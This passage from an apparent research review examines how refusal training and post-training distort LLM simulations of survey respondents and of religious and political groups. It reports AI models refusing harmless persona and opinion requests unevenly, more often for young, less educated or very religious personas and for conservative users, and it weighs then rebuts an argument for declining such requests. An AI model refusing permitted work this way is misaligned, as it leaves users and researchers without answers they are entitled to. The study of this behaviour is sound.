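Removing refusal behaviour made answers more varied in only one of the three models, and only slightly, which suggests that refusal is not the main cause of narrow answers. On the most sensitive question, whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, removing refusal made gpt-oss less accurate and Gemma more accurate. However, deleting a direction can damage other abilities, and it doesn't undo everything a model learned from safety examples. A random forest, a standard statistical method with no safety training, also gave answers that were too narrow, with a ratio of 0.72, so predicting individuals from limited information evidently narrows answers whatever the method.

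Refusals and narrowing may also develop at different times. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked models 29 sensitive survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Olmo 3 32B refused 9 percent of them after training on example answers, 19 percent after preference training and 36 percent after reinforcement learning. The closely related Olmo 3.1 32B lost most of its variety during training on example answers, before the stages in which most of Olmo 3's rise in refusals occurred. The accuracy of the answers Olmo 3 32B gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match with each country's average, so the extra refusals did not come with a loss of knowledge.

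When a model began to refuse a question, the researchers also read the probabilities it gave to the valid answers at that point. These were closer to the real distributions (average divergence 0.259) than the answers the models gave openly (0.320). The comparison is imperfect because the refused questions may have been easier than the answered ones. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the advantage in matching countries' averages disappeared. Still, the results suggest that a model can have a reasonable estimate even when it refuses to answer.

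Ziaei's results for GPT-4o provide another check because they include both sensitive and ordinary questions. The table shows the spread of GPT-4o's answers relative to people's, averaged over the 12 countries.

| Question | Spread relative to people |
|---|---|
| Importance of family | 0.03 |
| Confidence in the government | 0.49 |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 0.82 |
| Whether men make better political leaders | 1.00 |
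| Confidence in churches, mosques or temples | 1.09 |
| Whether a man may beat his wife | 0.00 |

A question's sensitivity doesn't predict how much variety the answers lose. GPT-4o lost half of the spread on confidence in the government, which is not an especially sensitive topic, and little or none on homosexuality, women in politics and religious institutions. Its answers also lacked variety on the importance of family, but this does little harm because almost everyone says that family is very important. On wife-beating, GPT-4o gave the strongest possible condemnation for every persona, although Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on a scale where 1 means "never justifiable" and 10 means "always". This looks like trained caution, but the strongest condemnation is also the most common answer worldwide, so a model that gives best guesses would often choose it even without such caution.

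Researchers could try to separate these causes by extending an experiment on false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trains models on safety examples that contain a statement of refusal, an explanation of the danger, or both. With 256 to 2,048 examples, models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless requests than the others. If researchers added a model trained without safety examples and gave every model the same survey questions, they could measure how much refusal training itself changes the answers for each group.

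### Remedies as tests of the cause

If post-training only made the most likely answer more likely, sampling more randomly should bring back the others. Ziaei tested this on two models that had extra training on survey answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7 percent of the 70B Tulu model's answers and left the distance between its answers and people's essentially unchanged. The other answers had become so improbable that ordinary sampling rarely produced them. Temperatures above 1 might produce them more often, but Ziaei did not test any.

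Asking for percentages works better. Ziaei had GPT-4o state a probability for each answer a persona might give, and drew one answer at random using those probabilities.

| GPT-4o | Exact answers | Spread relative to people | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona prompt | 51.2% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Told to answer as a random member of the group | 45.2% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Stated probabilities | 39.5% | 1.34 | 0.57 |

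On the question about wife-beating, stated probabilities raised the spread from zero to almost exactly the human level. GPT-4o must therefore have had some information about the variety of answers, which it did not use when playing respondents. But the method also gave twice the real spread on the importance of family, where people disagreed little.

Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, because always giving the most common answer predicts more individuals correctly than drawing answers in the proportions people give them. A researcher who chooses models by how many individuals they predict correctly will therefore tend to choose those that leave out minority answers.

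Training on survey data can also reduce the spread of a model's answers. Ziaei trained the Tulu model to prefer each respondent's real answer to a different answer from someone else. The model's accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, and the distance between its answers and people's fell from 0.69 to 0.55. But the spread of its answers also fell, from 0.64 to 0.50, and was only 0.11 for Nigerians. Suh and colleagues instead trained models to match the percentage of each group that gave each answer, which rewards a model for including minority answers.

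Even a reward based on percentages can make a model's answers less varied. Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B with a reward that depended on how popular each answer was among people in the same country. If 60 percent of people say yes, for example, yes scores 1 point and no scores two-thirds of a point. A model that says yes 60 percent of the time then averages 0.87 points, while one that always says yes averages 1. As this arithmetic predicts, the spread of the model's answers fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

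Ziaei recovered part of the spread by replacing about 5 percent of the survey-trained Tulu model's answers with answers from Qwen 3.5 9B, which had no survey training. On questions set aside for the test, the spread rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. For Nigerians, the spread rose from 0.13 to 0.36. A small share of less predictable answers can widen a distribution considerably, so this does not show that the second model can predict which Nigerians disagree.

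Zahraei, Tur and colleagues found that models refused less, and came closer to a country's average answer, when asked how an average person there would respond than when told to be that person. Base models gained almost nothing from the new wording, as one would expect if it works mainly by avoiding refusals that post-training introduced. But the answers also became less varied, and their divergence from people's full distribution of answers rose slightly, from 0.435 to 0.451, so reducing refusals doesn't guarantee a better picture of disagreement.

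Changing the preference data tests the cause more directly. In the experiment on summaries, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues rebuilt the training pairs so that faithful summaries of unwelcome claims became the preferred ones. Repeating only the preference stage with these pairs cut the gap between welcome and unwelcome claims from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Removing the safety examples narrowed it much less, which suggests that the choice of preferred replies matters beyond refusal training.

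Dierking and colleagues propose changing the goal of preference training itself. Besides the usual penalty for leaving the base model, with weight $b$, they add a penalty with weight $c$ when the mix of views in the model's answers departs from a target that the developer chooses. If $p(s)$ is the share of view $s$ after ordinary preference training and $t(s)$ is its target share, the best share under the new goal is

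$$p_{\text{new}}(s) \propto p(s)^{\,b/(b+c)}\; t(s)^{\,c/(b+c)} .$$

In the earlier example, preference training turned a 60/40 split into 92/8. With a target of 60/40, the result would be about 80/20 if the weights were equal and about 65/35 if $c$ were nine times $b$. The method changes how often each view appears but keeps the preferred way of expressing it, so in theory a developer can preserve disagreement without giving up good writing.

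Dierking and colleagues' practical version uses one model to identify relevant prompts and another to rate the stance of each answer. In two preliminary tests on a small Llama model, they rewarded one side of a cultural value and set a target mix of stances for a different value. The rewarded side came to dominate the answers on the first value, while the mix on the second moved closer to its target. They have not yet tested whether the method preserves a model's ability to answer from a view it doesn't favour.

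## Whether refusals remove or soften particular groups

Refusal training may distort how a model represents a few groups even if it has little effect on the overall variety of the model's answers. Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer as a very religious woman. The model may decline, so her view is missing from the results. It may answer more mildly than such women do, so the results include her view but understate it. Or it may answer as fully and bluntly as real people do.

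Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of social simulations, propose a persona adherence score that combines these outcomes:

$$PAS = (1-r)(1-b)\,a .$$

Here $r$ is the share of requests the model refuses, $b$ is how often it drops the role (for instance by starting "As an AI language model"), and $a$ is how well its remaining answers fit the persona's description, from 0 to 1. A model that refuses a fifth of the time but otherwise answers perfectly in role scores 0.8, and so does a model that never refuses but softens its answers enough to lower $a$ to 0.8. Refusals leave visible gaps in the data, while softened answers look complete, so a researcher needs all three values as well as the score. Even a perfect score would not establish fidelity, because it compares the answers with the description and not with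 real people, so a crude stereotype of a religious woman could score 1.

### An abortion questionnaire

In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) examined what models assume about women who have had abortions. They wrote 627 personas with the same proportions of ages, races, education levels and religions as the 627 American women in an earlier survey. Six models then filled in that survey's 20-item stigma questionnaire three times for each persona. Five never refused, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, refused at least once for 107 personas, or 17.1 percent.

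| Trait | Fewest refusals | Most refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | Somewhat religious, 7.8% | Very religious, 42.6% |
| Education | Some college, 4.2% | Less than high school, 61.2% |
| Age | 19 to 24, 6.6% | 15 to 18, 60.0% |
| Race or ethnicity | White, 8.1% | "Other", 75.0% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model's safety filters work most aggressively on personas with several signs of social vulnerability, such as being young, less educated, more religious or not White. This fits the last column of the table better than the rest of the data. Llama also refused for 24 percent of the personas who were not at all religious, 34 percent of those aged 40 or over and 17 percent of college graduates. For each of the four traits, it refused least for the most common category in the sample, so refusals may depend on how unusual a profile is as well as how vulnerable. The figure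 for "Other" is based on only 40 personas. The prompt template apparently addressed each of them as "a Other woman", which a small model may have handled badly.

When Llama refused, it sometimes said it could not create content that "promotes or condones abortion", although filling in the questionnaire does neither. Sometimes it objected that the persona was a minor. In other cases it objected to answer options that stigmatise women who have had abortions, but the questionnaire cannot measure stigma without those options.

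Llama often answered for a persona in one run and refused in another. The counts for each run imply that it refused once for 60 of the 107 personas, twice for 30 and all three times for 17, so repeated runs produced at least one answer for 90 of them.

### What missing answers do to a sample

Refusals can change a survey's result even if every answer the model gives is accurate. Suppose a researcher starts with 100 very religious and 100 somewhat religious personas and keeps only those for whom Llama answers all three times. At the rates above, about 57 very religious and 92 somewhat religious personas remain, so the very religious fall from half of the sample to 38 percent.

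Suppose that 60 percent of the very religious and 20 percent of the somewhat religious would agree with some statement. Agreement would be 40 percent in the full sample, but it is 35 percent among the remaining personas. A reader who saw only the total would underestimate how religious the population's opinions are, and could not detect the error from the remaining answers.

The size of this effect depends on how the researcher handles refusals. Sharma and colleagues averaged the available answers for each persona and dropped only the 17 personas that had none, so their sample hardly changed. A researcher who runs each persona once would lose about 9 percent of the answers, and one who requires three complete runs would lose 17 percent of the personas.

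Pollsters correct for missing people by weighting those who remain. Here, counting each remaining very religious persona 1.75 times and each somewhat religious one 1.09 times would restore the original balance. But the correction works only if the remaining personas resemble the missing ones. Llama refused especially often for people with little schooling, so the very religious personas it answered for are probably better educated than the ones it refused. Weighting by religiosity alone would not correct that difference.

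### Which matters more, the persona or the task

The other five models answered, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, and a larger experiment supports this. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how a person with one stated trait, such as being Muslim or being a transgender woman, would classify a text. They used 15 personas, nine wordings and three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. All the requests were harmless, so every refusal was a false refusal. The table shows the percentage of requests that some of the models refused.

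| Model | Logic | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 12.6 | 35.7 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1 | 1.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.2 | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1 | 7.7 | 13.2 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 14.7 |

The choice of model affected the refusal rate most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Newer versions of Llama and Qwen refused less than their predecessors, but Gemma 2 refused more than the original Gemma.

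Although the persona came third, it caused nearly all the refusals in some models. Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B almost never refused to rate offensiveness when the prompt mentioned no group. Averaged over models and tasks, refusals were most common for Black personas (14.7 percent) and White personas (12.3 percent), followed by transgender and Muslim personas at a little over 8 percent. The rate was 5.6 percent for Christian personas, 4.5 percent for atheists and 4.3 percent for men. The high rate for White personas suggests that any mention of race can trigger caution, whether or not the group is a minority.

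These tasks involve classifying texts, and the personas included no conservatives or liberals, so the results may not carry over to political opinions. Refusal rates can vary widely by subject. Llama 3.1 8B refused almost none of the logic questions, 6 percent of the offensiveness ratings, 9 percent of the attempts at the abortion questionnaire, and 30 percent of the political questions in a test described below.

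Models also refused more often when the prompt let them explain their answers than when it required a single label. For example, Gemma 2 9B refused 40 percent of the offensiveness ratings when it could explain its answers, three times its average. Survey experiments usually require a single letter, so they may show fewer refusals than a person would see when chatting with the same model.

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B 800 requests for demeaning text, changing only the target among 41 groups defined by nationality, gender, religion or sexual orientation. The models should have refused every time, but they refused more often for some groups than for others. Among religious groups, they refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists, with Christians and atheists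 also near the bottom. They refused more often for Mexicans than for Americans, Canadians or the French. Among gender groups, they refused most often for transgender people, except in GPT-4o, where the differences by gender were not statistically significant.

Although this experiment measures protection from abuse rather than willingness to speak for a group, Muslim and transgender people rank high in both studies. If safety examples often pair a group's name with abuse, a model could learn to treat the name as a warning sign and refuse harmless requests that contain it. Neither study tested this explanation by changing the training data, and it doesn't fit well with the high refusal rate for White personas.

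### Refusing conservatives more often than liberals

The most recent detailed figures on political questions come from *Framing the Narrative*, by Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026). They asked models questions based on national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each question followed a short biography of the user, and each of the 2,700 biographies gave a political ideology, race, gender, age and education level. The table covers the five models that refused at least 1 percent of these questions on the first attempt.

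| Model | All questions | Most-refused topic | Liberal user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Gaza, 59% | 21.2% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | Abortion, 72% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | Abortion, 23% | 3.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | Abortion, 30% | Differs by under 5 points | Differs by under 5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | Abortion, 17% | Differs by under 5 points | Differs by under 5 points |

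Three of the models refused conservatives noticeably more often than liberals. The reasons probably differ, because the models treated politically neutral users differently. Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral users 33.3 percent of the time, almost as often as conservatives, so its low refusal rate for liberals is the exception. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users only 11.9 percent of the time, less often than liberals or conservatives, so stating any ideology seems to have made it more likely to refuse.

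Developers also differ in which topics they treat as sensitive. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused nearly three-quarters of the abortion questions but only 4.5 percent of those on Gaza and 2.5 percent of those on Ukraine, while Llama 3.1 8B refused most on Gaza. Race had no consistent effect across models. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most, at 43 percent, while Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused White users most. This variation between developers suggests that the cause is refusal training rather than scarce data.

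The biography describes the person asking, not a role for the model to play, so these refusals leave a conservative user without an answer rather than removing a simulated conservative from a sample. The experiment can't show whether a model would refuse more or less often when asked to play a conservative than when a conservative user asks for the model's own opinion on abortion.

A low refusal rate can also hide a large loss of answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite explicitly refused only 5.4 percent of the time, but even after retries it gave a usable rating for just 59 percent of the prompts with biographies. In most of the other cases, it described the debate without choosing an answer, which might help a reader but leaves a survey without a rating. Ratings were missing for 47 percent of conservative users and 37 percent of liberal ones.

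Macmillan-Scott and colleagues checked how much missing answers could have distorted their results. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave liberal and conservative users answers that differed by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.58 when the researchers compared only questions that the model answered for both kinds of user, and 0.55 when they counted every missing answer as neutral. But answers that the model gave only when asked again differed by 0.47 points, which suggests that the questions it tends not to answer are not a random sample. If the answers still missing were as extreme as possible in either direction, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15. Answers that extreme are unlikely, but the width of the range shows how much researchers have to assume when about a fifth of the comparisons are incomplete.

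### How far refusals have fallen

Refusals of opinion questions were once far more common. In early 2024, *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 414 OpinionQA questions without assigning them a persona. Llama-2-7B-chat refused 51.4 percent of the questions, including the times it chose the survey's "Refused" option, but the 70-billion-parameter version refused under 10 percent. That May, *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) reported that open models differed widely in which statements about immigration, social welfare and LGBTQI rights they refused to respond to. They refused more often when the statements were in English, including translations into English.

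Most models now answer nearly all questions of this kind. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked their election questions without a biography, eight of twelve models gave a usable answer to at least 97 percent, including GPT-6 Luna with 100 percent. The other four were Claude Haiku 5.5 with 92 percent, Llama 4 Scout with 90, Llama 3.1 8B with 70 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 48. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2024, because the questions differ, the researchers retried some failures, and not every missing answer is a refusal. Progress has also been uneven, with refusal rates varying widely in Wightman and colleagues' European study.

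As refusals become rarer, the content of models' answers matters more. A developer can eliminate refusals by training a model to reply politely to everything, but the model's answers for a group with harsh opinions may then be milder than the group's own.

### Telling a softened answer from a narrow one

Softening can move a group's answers in the opposite direction from the general loss of variety in post-training, although the two can look alike. Suppose half of a group strongly condemns some behaviour, and the rest hold milder views. The invented table shows how a model might distort this mix of views.

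| | Strongly condemn | Condemn | Neutral | Accept | Strongly accept | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0.83 |
| Narrowed | 80% | 12% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.44 |
| Softened | 15% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.83 |

Narrowing makes this group look harsher than it is, because it increases the share of people giving the most common answer. Softening leaves the entropy unchanged and moves most of the group away from strong condemnation. A test can therefore separate the two only on questions where a group's most common answer is harsh or unpopular. GPT-4o's unanimous condemnation of wife-beating in Ziaei's study can't separate them, because the cautious answer was also the most common one.

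The abortion questionnaire gives some evidence of softening. Real women averaged 50 percent of the maximum score for self-judgement, which covered items such as feeling guilty or ashamed. The five models that Sharma and colleagues analysed in full averaged between 17 and 40 percent. Narrowing could contribute to this gap if most women chose mild answers and a minority chose very harsh ones. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for "a thoughtful, emotionally aware woman". Sharma and colleagues also tried a neutral prompt, but they used it to check differences between groups, not the overall level of self-judgement.

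Four of the five models exaggerated, rather than softened, the women's worry about other people's judgement. GPT-5.4 put it at 53 percent of the maximum, compared with 29 percent for the real women. The typical simulated woman was at peace with her decision but feared other people's judgement. All five models also preserved a religious difference found in the survey, with very religious personas judging themselves more harshly than somewhat religious ones. In one model, this difference was three times as large as in the survey.

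The models' answers about secrecy, by contrast, look more like a loss of variety. Asked how often they had withheld information about the abortion from someone close, 36 percent of the real women said "never". None of the models' 9,401 answers was "never".

Several papers report softened answers on other sensitive subjects. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes earlier work that found a "harmlessness bias", a shift towards socially desirable answers, on the topics where models matched public opinion worst. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) cites larger gaps between simulated and real samples on racial diversity, gender equality and identity politics than on neutral questions. Any of the causes discussed so far could produce a larger gap, so the direction of the shift is more useful evidence than its size.

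*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) suggests that safety training gives models a fixed way of reasoning about sensitive topics that a persona prompt can't override. It found that much the same personas performed best at judging texts whether the topic was gender, ethnicity or religion. This shows that the personas made little difference, but a model that had never learned how these groups differ would produce the same result.

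Softening can also begin before a model answers any questions. Researchers who need thousands of personas often have a model write them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that the descriptions became more positive as the model added more detail, with many words such as "love", "proud" and "community". Bitter or isolated people are then missing from the simulated population, even if a model later plays every persona perfectly.

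### Simulated partisans who drift into agreement

Debates between simulated partisans allow a more direct test of whether each side keeps its position. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models played Republicans, Democrats and neutral participants. The Democrats and neutrals mostly stayed near their starting positions, while the Republicans consistently moved towards the Democrats. The results fit a pull towards the model's own default opinions, which would most affect the role furthest from them. A general tendency to compromise would have moved both sides.

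The way the researchers ran the debate affected this drift. In one comparison, Republicans moved towards Democratic positions when the moderator announced the concluding remarks, but kept moving to the right when the moderator did not. The model may have learned that people are conciliatory when they sum up a debate, even if their opinions haven't changed. If so, a researcher who recorded only the final statements would wrongly conclude that the Republicans had become more moderate.

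In another experiment, *The Social Laboratory* (2025) staged 362 debates between copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a neutral moderator and no instruction to agree. The final positions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven. The paper describes a strong innate tendency towards consensus. However, two people who disagree about gun control still talk about the same things in much the same words, so this measure may overstate agreement. The variety of arguments also fell after the first round, which is better evidence of agreement, though the debaters may have started to repeat themselves.

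Simulated debates do not always end in consensus. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) ran the same simulation with several commercial models. The agents reached consensus with some models, but stayed divided or grew further apart with others. The division appeared only when the researchers gave the agents committed personas or an identity, and the test covered just two issues, both in economic policy. Still, the differences show that a result from one model, such as the small Llama in the earlier debates, may reflect that model more than simulated debate in general.

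Extra training might keep a model in a partisan role when a prompt can't. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) argues that prompted personas are too fragile for this, and trains one agent for each Flemish party on that party's 2019 manifesto. Each agent can also look up passages of the manifesto while it negotiates. This suits a simulation of coalition talks, where the parties' official positions matter. It is less suitable for representing a party's voters, many of whom disagree with parts of the manifesto or have never read it.

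### The case for declining, and the reply

One could argue that a model should decline to play members of a group because it would likely produce a caricature. Taillandier and colleagues write that personas tend to revert to generic, socially acceptable answers under ordinary prompts, but that stronger attempts to make them distinctive can turn them into exaggerated or toxic stereotypes. The 2024 study of misportrayed identity groups described earlier supports this worry, since models overstated the hardships of belonging to a racial group even more than outsiders did.

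The abortion questionnaire shows how answering can do harm. In the real survey, Black women worried less about other people's judgement than White women did, by 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 3 after adjusting for other traits. Four of the five models reversed this and gave Black personas more worry, by up to 0.22 points. All five also portrayed women with only a high school education as more isolated than those with some college, the opposite of what the survey found. A support service that relied on these answers would expect worry and isolation in the wrong women. The health experts who reviewed the results warned against inferring a woman's feelings from her demographic traits at all, and recommended that a chatbot ask about her circumstances instead.

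Developers have another reason to be cautious. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) shows that a legitimate persona can lead a model to give a harmful answer even when nobody intended harm. A faithful portrait of a group whose members despise another group will contain contempt, and someone may read it without seeing the prompt that explains it.

The paper trains a model that lets users choose how much weight to give safety and staying in persona. The paper's preferred answers aim for both, using principles of global citizenship endorsed by UNESCO as common ground. This may work well in conversation, but a persona whose real counterparts reject those principles can't both follow them and represent those people accurately. In a survey, the safer setting would therefore produce the softened answers a researcher wants to avoid.

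The reply to the argument for declining is that refusing to answer also misrepresents people. Sharma and colleagues point out that Llama's refusals suppressed answers for the profiles whose experience of stigma the questionnaire was designed to capture. Readers can check a caricature against real answers and object to it, but they can easily overlook a missing group once the remaining answers are reported as a percentage.

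The caricature argument also doesn't justify the refusals that models actually produce. If impersonation is the problem, a model should refuse every time, whether the persona is a somewhat religious woman or a very religious one. Llama instead answered for most of its personas, refused far more often for some groups than for others, and often refused a persona in one run but answered in another. The resulting sample was missing some of the people and still contained whatever stereotypes the model had learned.

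A model could decline to speak as a very religious woman and still report what share of such women gave each answer in a survey, including the harsh answers. It probably has a reasonable estimate for many questions, as Zahraei, Tur and colleagues found when they read the probabilities behind refusals in their study of the Middle East and North Africa. Giving percentages would also let the model report contempt or shame without voicing either.

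## How chatbots portray religious and political groups

People who want to know what Catholics or conservatives think usually ask a chatbot in their own words or ask it for advice, rather than giving it a persona and a questionnaire. The answer includes some groups' views and leaves others out. Because such answers contain no percentages to compare with survey results, researchers count which perspectives the answers mention or check whether a chatbot treats opposing groups alike.

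### Advice that leaves religion out

In May 2026 the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI released the AllFaith Benchmark, a set of tests of how models handle religion. The consortium's members come from four universities with religious ties: Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish) (Religion News Service, *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say*, 2026). These researchers have a stake in how much attention religion receives, so how they built the tests matters.

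Carty, Fulda and Reade (2026) make the case for the AllFaith project in *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied*, one of the three AllFaith papers. They reviewed over 12,000 papers on bias in language models. According to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), 0.2 percent of those papers, or about 24, address religious bias.

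In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions about everyday ethical and personal problems, such as whether friends may lie to each other or how to save a marriage after infidelity. None of the questions was about religion. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether each answer mentioned any religious idea, practice or leader, counting even a passing reference to prayer or a rabbi. Only 8.4 percent of the answers did.

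The researchers also surveyed 1,125 American adults, who each read ten questions and rated whether they expected an answer to refer to religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives the figures for three topics.

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

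The way Wingate and colleagues chose their questions created part of this gap. They started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers. Most of the 150 came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and language models had already filtered those, with instructions to keep only questions that would be hard to answer well without religion or spirituality. Another 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials. The 8.4 percent figure therefore does not estimate how often chatbots mention religion in ordinary advice.

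The full set of 343 questions gives a fairer picture. Across it, people's expectations had a correlation of only 0.26 with how much the models referred to religion, so the models often brought it up on different questions from the ones where people expected it. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since each question had only about 33 ratings and the averages clustered around "maybe". Another possible reason is that the survey asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone who would expect a friend to mention prayer may not want a chatbot to do so.

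Some of the scoring is debatable too. The paper presents one answer as an example of silence on religion, though it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". Another answer gives the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years, and the paper treats the lack of a creation story as an omission.

Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion more readily in abstract questions about death or truth than in practical ones about grief or marriage. But in the paper's results section, scores are relatively high for grief and low for questions about meaning and ethics, which matches the table above. Different parts of the paper may describe different sets of questions. Until that is clear, the evidence is stronger for a general shortage of religious references than for any ranking of topics.

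### Advice on changing religion

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), an AllFaith paper on conversion, tests whether models treat particular faiths differently when religion is the subject. The researchers wrote messages from a user who has belonged to one religion for life, feels drawn to another and wants the model's thoughts. The messages covered 14 identities, including atheism and agnosticism, which gives 182 possible changes (14 × 13). Twenty models answered every message, and GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people rated a sample of 28 answers and agreed closely with GPT-5.4's ratings.

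If $J_r$ is the average rating when the user wants to join religion $r$, and $L_r$ is the average when the user wants to leave it, the model's preference for that religion is

$$\Delta_r = J_r - L_r .$$

The preference score measures only unequal treatment, so a model that responds to every change with the same caution has a preference of zero for every religion, as does one that responds to every change with the same approval.

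All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. On average they also favoured the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, while atheism and agnosticism ranked near the bottom. Groups can rank low for different reasons. The odds that a model supported joining were 67 percent lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, but only 17 percent lower for atheism. Atheism ranked low mainly because models often supported leaving it, with odds about twice as high as for leaving Catholicism.

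The averages also hide disagreement between models. Grok 4.20, which had the strongest preferences overall, favoured atheism and agnosticism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 disfavoured both. Buddhism was nearly neutral on average because some models favoured it and others disfavoured it. When news reports call agnostics "somewhat disfavored", they are describing an average across models, not what a user of any one chatbot would see. Some reports mention only 14 models, but the papers' tests covered 27 for religious references and 20 for conversion advice.

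Israelsen and colleagues don't judge whether these preferences amount to bias, since religions differ in how they receive converts and treat people who leave. GPT-5.4 warned a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about shunning and pressure to conform. If such warnings are accurate, a chatbot that encouraged every conversion equally would withhold information the user needs. But a model that learned about Jehovah's Witnesses mainly from critics and former members would give the same warnings even if most members had a different experience, so ratings of encouragement aren't enough to establish whether the warnings are accurate.

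The researchers suspect that post-training shapes the preferences. The religions the user was leaving and joining explained 30 percent of the variation in ratings, general differences between models explained 15 percent, and differences in how particular models treated particular religions explained 21 percent. Claude models, for instance, tended to discourage any change of religion, while the others tended to encourage it. Post-training is a plausible cause of such differences, but developers' pretraining data also differ, and the study included no base models to help separate the two.

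### Matched requests from opposing sides

Tests of political even-handedness also compare how a model responds when only the side changes. In Anthropic's published version, a model receives two mirrored requests, such as one for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and one for an essay opposing them. Another model then judges whether the first model helped equally with both or declined both. The score is the share of pairs treated equally. Phan, Kim and colleagues ran this test in May 2026 in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*.

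| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% |

A model that declined every request would score as perfectly even-handed, so a high score doesn't show that a model will discuss politics.

A model can help equally with requests about two groups and still treat the groups differently in what it writes. Phan and colleagues also asked models to praise and to criticise 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and had a judge compare the tone, emphasis and caveats of the two answers. On this measure of equal treatment, GPT-5.5 scored only 38 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41 percent and Grok 4.3 25 percent. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm, including abuse cover-ups and authoritarianism. Given the same request about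 Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations, stressing that Muslims are diverse. The answer about Christianity also acknowledged that Christians are diverse, but it gave a much harsher picture of the religion as a whole.

The stricter test assumes that the two subjects in a pair deserve the same treatment. That assumption is easier to defend for two requests about gun laws than for two presidents with different records. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, including its own, but other judges ranked the models in the same order.

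Changing the judge can shift scores by more than the gap between the leading models. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade the same pairs of political texts from 11 models. One judge rated 85.9 percent of the pairs even-handed, and another rated 97.2 percent even-handed. However, the judges agreed on which topics were problematic. The judge used for the main results rated between 60 and 75 percent of pairs even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with about 85 percent across all 14 topics. All 11 models erred in the same direction on these three topics.

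Amayuelas and colleagues also tested whether the language of a request affects where a chatbot's neutral texts fall between the two sides of an issue. In each of 16 languages, every model wrote texts for a position, against it and with no assigned side, and the researchers compared the neutral texts with the other two kinds. Language accounted for about five times as much of the consistent variation as the choice of model. But language, model and topic together explained only 12 percent of the total variation. The rest came from differences between texts written for the same side, topic and language, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. All the models received the same translations, so a slightly loaded phrase in Greek or Thai could look like an effect of the language.

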